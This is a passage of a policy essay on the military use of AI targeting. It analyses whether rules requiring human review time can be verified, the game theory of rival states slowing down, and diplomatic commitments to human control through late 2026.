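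A state could cheat by having someone press buttons at the console for show while software chose the targets. It could also use unregistered weapons or refuse to hand over an embarrassing record. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. The scheme would also have to expand to crewed aircraft and cruise missiles, because systems such as Maven recommend targets for those too.

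The organisation could count the hashes without opening any records, so a rate cap would be fairly easy to check. But the time stamps would also show anyone who stole the database how many attacks a force had made, and when, so Gubrud and Altmann are a little too optimistic when they write that a stolen database would contain only gibberish.

### Timers, desks and exercises

A hardware timer would prevent a hurried approval instead of recording it. A chip in the console could refuse to send an order until 30 minutes after someone opened the file. Lamberth and Scharre suggest building rules into read-only memory or special-purpose chips, which a software update can't change. An inspector who finds the right chip with its seal unbroken knows that this console can't send an order early, but there may be another console without a timer. Officers could also open every file at dawn and let the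 timers run out before reading any of them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covers 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, and lists hardware off-switches and remote disablement among those that still need research. A timer on a weapon console is a much simpler device, but the army it was meant to restrain would have physical control of it for years.

Inspectors could instead count people. At 1,000 targets a day, the two-person, 30-minute rule described earlier would require about 42 reviewers on duty at any time. A headquarters with six desks can't be following that rule unless the other reviewers work somewhere else, but 42 desks wouldn't prove compliance, because the reviewers may still approve targets in 20 seconds. An army could also borrow staff for the inspection, especially if inspectors had to give as much warning as they did under the Vienna Document. This check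 exposes more secrets than any of the others, because a command post is one of the first places an enemy would bomb.

Exercises reveal less to foreign observers, because the host chooses what they see. A host can easily follow the rules for a week, so a slow exercise shows only that its forces can work slowly. Observers may learn more from what forces never practise, since a navy that has never exercised with automatic attack switched on is unlikely to rely on it in a war. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need large-scale testing under full autonomy, which is hard to conceal.

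This reasoning fails for decision-support systems, because staff can practise fast approvals indoors on simulated targets. It works best for autonomous ships and aircraft that operate near another country's forces, because those forces can observe their behaviour. Even there, Lamberth and Scharre warn, a software update could change the behaviour overnight.

### Thirty minutes or thirty seconds?

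An outsider who can't get into the command post can't work out the review time from the strikes. Suppose an army hits 40 targets an hour and says that an officer reviews each one for 30 minutes. That would take 20 officers, but a single officer who spent 30 seconds on each target could approve the same number in 20 minutes.

The strike rate is informative only if the outsider also knows how many reviewers there are. With 20 officers on duty and 120 strikes an hour, the average review can't exceed ten minutes. But this assumes that the officers review targets while the strikes are under way. The pace of the first American strikes on Iran revealed almost nothing about review times, because many of the targets came from an old list.

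The timing of individual strikes is more useful. Suppose a country moves missile launchers out of hiding one at a time, and its enemy photographs each area every two hours.

| Stage | With a 30-minute review | With a 30-second review |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher waits in the open until the enemy photographs it | 0 to 120 minutes | 0 to 120 minutes |
| Officer reviews the target | 30 minutes | Half a minute |
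| Missile flies to the target | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| **Total time in the open** | **40 to 160 minutes** | **10.5 to 130.5 minutes** |

If a launcher is destroyed within 40 minutes of leaving its shelter, that proves the review was too short. An enemy that rushes its reviews will make about a quarter of its strikes that quickly, so after ten strikes there is a 94% chance that at least one has exposed the violation. If a drone watches the area constantly, a single strike is enough, because the rushed strike arrives after 10.5 minutes instead of 40.

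The country under attack could therefore probably tell a 30-minute review from a 30-second one, because it knows when its launchers moved, but a third country usually wouldn't know this. The method also fails if the rule exempts fleeting targets, or if officers have approved in advance strikes on any launcher found in a certain area. Even when the method works, the evidence appears only once the missiles arrive, which is too late to calm a crisis.

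An army could approve a target in 30 seconds and then hold the missile for another 29 and a half minutes to hide how quickly it had decided. This would still slow the fighting, but it would be a poor result for civilians living nearby because the target would not have had a real review.

### How often governments go without checks

Many arms control agreements have no means of checking compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the first level, someone verifies what states do. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The fourth level is no oversight, and it includes nearly 40% of the agreements, or about 50. The agreements come from a database that the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala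 University first released in 2024.

The 40% figure is a reasonable rough count, which Tefera and colleagues produced during a two-day research event. They wrote in their heading that 40% of regulated *weapons* have no oversight, but they counted agreements, each of them once, whether it covers thousands of warheads or very little.

Leklem and Maheshwari say their top level of verification involves an independent body, but they include the INF Treaty and START, under which the two governments inspected each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, used the same database and found that the parties did their own inspecting in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in two-country agreements. It counted 99 mechanisms across 31 of the 128 agreements, or about a quarter of them. Leklem and Maheshwari put the number of agreements with this kind of verification at 33.

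In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) gave 31 agreements a score out of 100 for the strength of their verification. START I scored highest, at 59, while the convention banning biological weapons scored 19, so a weapon's danger is a poor guide to how closely governments check it. They attribute the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that Washington and Moscow were equally able and eager to inspect each other. This is plausible, but their score doesn't measure symmetry, so it can't test the explanation.

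Strict checks don't seem to deter governments from ratifying an agreement they have signed. Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, found no significant link between the number of verification mechanisms in an agreement and the share of signatories that failed to ratify it. But the database contains only agreements that governments reached, so it omits negotiations that collapsed over inspections, such as the talks on a full test ban in 1963.

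The 40% figure also doesn't measure whether governments kept the unchecked agreements. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But armies give up very little by obeying those bans, and they could lose a battle if their targeting process were slower.

### Tools made for data centres

Researchers have written a great deal since 2025 about checking agreements on AI, but most of it concerns chips and the training of large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips over several months. Three rely on technology, much of which does not exist yet: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other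 three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies.

Other work addresses parts of this problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers finding AI chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming the results of safety tests. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses ways to track chips, and the methods in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) include video tours of data centres to confirm that exported chips are where they should be. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records traffic on a data centre's link to the outside world.

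These tools would do little to verify a delay in targeting. Training a leading model takes a huge building and a lot of electricity, but a trained model can rank targets on far fewer chips. Even an inspector who knew where every chip was couldn't tell how long an officer had looked at a photograph. Fujimoto and Benz discuss military AI mainly to argue that nobody yet has adequate methods for verifying it.

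The methods that rely on people carry over best, and they need no new technology. The reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza came from intelligence officers who talked to a journalist. A treaty could protect such people and give them somewhere to report, although Baker and colleagues caution that it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work. Witnesses may never come forward if their government punishes leaks harshly.

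### Delays that need no inspector

A delay can stop a country from acting on its own mistakes, and it can reassure a rival that no sudden attack is coming. Only the reassurance requires the rival to see the delay.

*Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) makes this argument about nuclear weapons. It proposes that the United States and Russia keep all their forces at low readiness without revealing their actual alert status. An earlier version, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, gives the example of submarines that stay out of range of their targets. They can't take part in a mistaken launch on warning, even if no one can verify where they are. Secrecy also removes one cause of a re-alerting race, because neither side can see the other putting its missiles back on alert.

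Arms Control Wonk (2005) objected that this much secrecy seemed impossible to maintain, and that partial knowledge could be worse than none. If American analysts learned that Russia had taken the batteries out of its missiles, they might wrongly conclude in a crisis that it was putting them back. The objection is good for missiles but weaker for a software setting, because analysts can see much less of it to misread. However, a hidden delay would not reduce the rival's fear.

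A state could therefore adopt some delays unilaterally for its own protection. Requiring a recent photograph of a target that has been on a list for years takes very little effort. A circuit breaker on a drone swarm protects the swarm's owner from starting a war through a software fault. Keeping automatic attack switched off makes sense for a fleet that could survive the first shot.

A cap on strikes is different, because a rival that ignored it could hit far more targets in the first days of a war. A promise to shoot second carries a similar risk for a fleet that is easy to destroy. Before accepting either, a careful government would want proof that the other side was bound as well.

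## Whether rival states would accept slower systems

Proof that a rival is keeping to a delay reassures a government only if that government would rather be slow when its rival is slow. Otherwise, it might conclude from the same proof that it can now win by being fast. Its preference depends largely on what it would gain from speed, which differs greatly between launching nuclear missiles and choosing targets for conventional ones.

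### Two slow armies, or one

Suppose two equally strong countries each choose between a slow system and a fast one. This table shows the results for one country, scored out of ten, under two sets of assumptions.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both are slow | 6 | 8 |
| It is fast and its rival is slow | 8 | 6 |
| Both are fast | 4 | 3 |
| It is slow and its rival is fast | 1 | 1 |

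In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It scores 8 instead of 6 against a slow rival, and 4 instead of 1 against a fast one. Both countries therefore go fast and get 4 each, although they would get 6 each if both went slow.

In an assurance problem, each country prefers to be slow if the other is, perhaps because a fast system could start a war by mistake and would win little that the country wants. It goes fast only for fear of being the slow one. If q is the chance that the rival is slow, staying slow is the better choice when:

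8q + (1 − q) > 6q + 3(1 − q)

This holds when q is above 50%. As with Schelling's threshold, a country can change this figure by protecting its forces. If most of its forces would survive, raising the score for being slow against a fast rival from 1 to 2.5, the country could stay slow as long as q was above 20%.

Countries with an assurance problem mainly need reasons to believe each other. Hotlines help, and so do small steps that one side can take first without much risk, as the United States did when it took its bombers off alert in 1991.

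Countries in a prisoner's dilemma need a way to detect and punish cheating. With the scores above, a country that secretly goes fast gains 2 points for every month in which nobody notices. Once its rival finds out and speeds up too, the cheater loses 2 points a month compared with keeping the deal. A country that cheats unnoticed for six months can therefore expect to gain overall unless it expects to deal with its rival for more than six months afterwards. Navies that meet every week for decades easily meet that condition. Armies at war may not, because the side that gains an advantage in the first month may have won before the other can respond.

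The two problems differ in whether a government would still want the fast system if it knew for certain that its rival was slow. Governments mostly would not want automated nuclear launch in that case, since a country gains almost nothing by being able to start a nuclear war without a person. They usually would still want faster conventional targeting, because an artillery force that can fire ten minutes after finding an enemy gun will beat one that needs forty.

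Some of the best-known uses of AI targeting have been against opponents that could not offer a comparable slowdown in return, as when the United States fought Iran and Israel fought Hamas. In such wars, pressure to slow down has to come from law, allies, voters or the attacker's own wish to avoid mistakes. An agreement between great powers might not change how these wars are fought.

### Five conditions and two cases

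Lamberth and Scharre looked at why some past arms control worked. Governments were willing to restrain a weapon when its horror or its danger to stability outweighed its military value. The restraint tended to last when the rule was clear, other countries could detect violations, and only a few countries had to agree.

| Condition | AI in nuclear launch | AI in conventional targeting |
|---|---|---|
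| Military value | Low for a country whose forces can survive an attack | High |
| Horror or instability | Extreme | Disputed, since supporters say it makes strikes more precise |
| Clear rule | Yes, if a person must order every launch | Hard, because a review time is a matter of degree and needs exceptions |
| Detectability | Poor | Poor for reviews, better for the behaviour of ships and aircraft |
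| Number of parties | Nine nuclear-armed states | Dozens, and the technology is mostly civilian |

A weapon's horror is not enough to make states give it up. Lamberth and Scharre note that nuclear weapons are far worse than chemical weapons, yet governments have banned chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are much more useful to them. The case for agreement on nuclear launch is therefore that automation adds little to a force that can already retaliate.

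The rule is also clear only for the launch order itself. Software that assesses a warning or ranks the president's options can shape the decision without making it, and a rule against such software would need a definition of AI. Lamberth and Scharre think a plain "no AI" rule would be too vague to work.

They also think a state probably couldn't tell whether its rival was limiting AI in nuclear command. This would make an agreement unworkable in a prisoner's dilemma, but it matters less in an assurance problem, because a government that doesn't want an automatic launch system has little reason to build one secretly.

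Conventional targeting falls short on almost every condition. Lamberth and Scharre observe that weapons can be easier to ban before armies rely on them, and the American military already relies on Maven. Complete bans have also survived wars better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, which suggests that a required review time with exceptions would be less likely to last through a war than one without them.

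Two earlier limits on warfare failed in ways that a limit on AI targeting could too. Before the First World War, governments had banned only projectiles that spread poison gas, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres and claim to have complied. A limit on "autonomous weapons" would leave a similar gap if it didn't cover software whose targets officers approve in 20 seconds. In August 1940, after months in which Germany and Britain had avoided bombing each other's cities, German bombers hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. One careless unit among hundreds of command posts could break a targeting rule just as easily.

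Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. He found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other nearly always did too. This gives reason to doubt that states would keep a promise about the pace of strikes in wartime, although democracies sometimes kept to treaties for longer after an enemy had broken them.

Rules for autonomous ships and aircraft that meet in peacetime have better prospects than either case in the table. The craft's behaviour is visible, a few navies could adopt the rules first, and a captain who breaks them will face the same rival again. However, the rules would not affect target lists.

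### Who is tempted to automate

Some nuclear states have more reason than others to keep people in charge. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that its forces could survive a first strike and retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A country with well-hidden submarines gains little from software that launches within seconds, and would run a greater risk of launching by mistake. But a country that expects to lose its missiles and leaders in the first few minutes may think that risk is worth taking.

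He expects Russia, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted than the United States. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a huge nuclear warhead, and Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. The general who ran the US Air Force's nuclear forces said in 2016 that the new B-21 bomber would have a crew, because he liked "the man in the loop".

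These examples fit the argument but can't prove it, and Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence is still thin. Horowitz also suggests that authoritarian governments may automate because they distrust their own soldiers. Russia and North Korea are authoritarian as well as less secure, so their choices would fit either explanation. The Soviet Union also developed Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliation, when it had thousands of warheads. It may have worried less about losing its weapons than about losing the people who could order their use.

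His argument also connects the two cases in the table. If AI lets one side win a conventional war within days, a losing nuclear state may fear defeat before it can make a considered decision. It might respond by adopting launch on warning or by letting field commanders use nuclear weapons on their own authority. Countries already plan for conventional defeat, as Horowitz notes, so these responses aren't inevitable.

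AI could also weaken a state's confidence directly, by finding its mobile missiles and submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will be easy. An attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once, and the launchers would keep moving while the attacker's missiles were in flight. But leaders may act on the mere belief that a rival can do it. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that India attacked infrastructure linked to Pakistan's nuclear weapons in their 2025 war. India denied hitting a nuclear site, but Pakistani planners probably care more about whether India could hit one.

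If Horowitz is right, a pledge of human control is easiest to get from the states least likely to give up that control anyway. Making other states' forces harder to destroy would probably do more good than a pledge, but American officials are unlikely to want North Korea's missiles to be better protected from attack. A rival can offer a smaller concession, such as not flying armed drones near mobile launchers.

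### The case for speed

According to Kimball, the Pentagon wants AI to provide what it calls "decision advantage", the ability to understand a situation, decide and act before the enemy can. By the time a slower enemy has responded to one move, the faster side has made another. Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, described this in 2015 as operating at "machine speed". Supporters of decision advantage see it as a way to prevent wars, since a government that expects to lose the first week may decide not to attack.

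Taiwan shows why officers take this seriously. A Chinese invasion fleet might need about six hours to cross the strait, and its ships would be easiest to sink during the crossing. Defence planners therefore see a rule that slows targeting as helping the invader.

The objection is strong against a rate cap, because a cap of 200 strikes a day might lose the defenders the island. It is much weaker against a review time, which delays only the first strikes if there are enough reviewers. The defenders could avoid even that delay by reviewing ship types in advance.

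American officials also expect China or Russia to cheat. They have accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, and a hurried review would be much harder to detect than a banned missile. Chinese planners, who know how quickly the United States struck Iran, have similar reason to doubt an American promise.

The fear of cheating is a good reason to reject a one-sided limit on targeting, but not to automate a nuclear launch. If Russia secretly let software launch its missiles, the United States would face a greater risk of an accidental Russian launch. Automating American launches too would add the risk of an accidental American launch without reducing the Russian risk.

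Supporters of fast targeting also say that it shortens wars and so saves lives. An army that kills twice as many civilians a day must end the war in less than half the time to kill fewer overall. It might do so if the enemy can't fight without a few hundred radars, bridges and headquarters. But the American campaign in Iran went on for weeks after its very fast first day, which shows that a government can keep fighting after losing a great many targets. This doesn't prove that speed failed, because a slower campaign might have lasted even longer.

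### What governments have promised

The diplomatic record to December 2026 is mostly promises that a person will be involved. None of the texts below specifies how much time that person should have.

| Text | What it asks of people | What it asks about time |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Appropriate care, and a way to switch systems off | Nothing |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing |
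| UN resolution on nuclear command, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of command systems | Nothing binding; the preamble mentions it |
| US–China understanding in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Nothing known |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Human oversight | Nothing announced |

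The United States launched the Political Declaration in February 2023. Horowitz counts 60 countries that have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The first version included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version that November left it out. The remaining text is a set of good practices, such as training users and testing systems, which an army could follow while reviewing each target for only a few seconds.

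On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This does not require slower systems, since it would be consistent with a president having two minutes to decide and picking whichever option the software ranked first.

The UN addressed the problem of time more directly a year later, when the preamble of the General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) expressed concern about "shortened action and response windows", especially when leaders are deciding whether to launch. The operative paragraphs demand human control and oversight and urge nuclear states to publish policies under which AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own, but they don't ask for a longer window.

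The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that the other nuclear weapons states, including China, abstained.

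Britain and France thus opposed a text that cites their own policy of human control. The most likely reason is that nuclear states dislike other countries making demands about their forces, since several of the opponents had already made the same promise. Horowitz lists China, France, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as having said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

Kimball calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, because nuclear states haven't agreed on what it means or how to hold anyone to it. He wants regular reports and independent audits. He also wants governments to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would do more than his other proposals to give leaders time.

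China and the United States went a little further in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Like a hotline, the channel could give leaders a reason to wait, but only if officials in Beijing answer it.

Two months later, Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The public account comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

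The promise's scope is also uncertain. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The promise may not cover an ordinary air strike if it applies only to major actions. Even if it applies to every decision, the officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each name would still satisfy it.

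The negotiations in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons there for years. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the group's 2023 mandate, which was to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let the experts draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding.

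Most governments want to go further, and on 29 October 2026 a UN committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on AI weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China had abstained on a similar resolution in the General Assembly in December 2025. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 30 days over two years, ending with a draft protocol in 2028.

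The convention works by consensus, so the five opponents could block what 163 countries wanted. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The agreement kept Schialer's timetable but not his commitment to a protocol, and governments will decide later whether the result is binding. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

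The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted that there was no mandate to negotiate binding rules. Whether rules are legally binding may matter less than either side thinks. Lamberth and Scharre find that governments have broken binding treaties and kept informal deals, depending mostly on whether they feared that rivals would respond in kind. A treaty that Russia and the United States refused to join would do little for crisis stability, because it would bind neither of the two largest nuclear powers.

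The Geneva talks could still produce a rule about time. In 2023 the expert group concluded that states should, when necessary, limit how long and over how large an area an autonomous weapon operates. The Red Cross proposes similar limits, but neither set would cover systems such as Maven.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on keeping people in control of AI. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Sharing incident reports could help governments avoid mistaking a malfunction for an attack. But the G20 includes the United States and Russia, which have just resisted a treaty in Geneva. The British plan also includes no minimum time for military decisions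 that they could accept or refuse.
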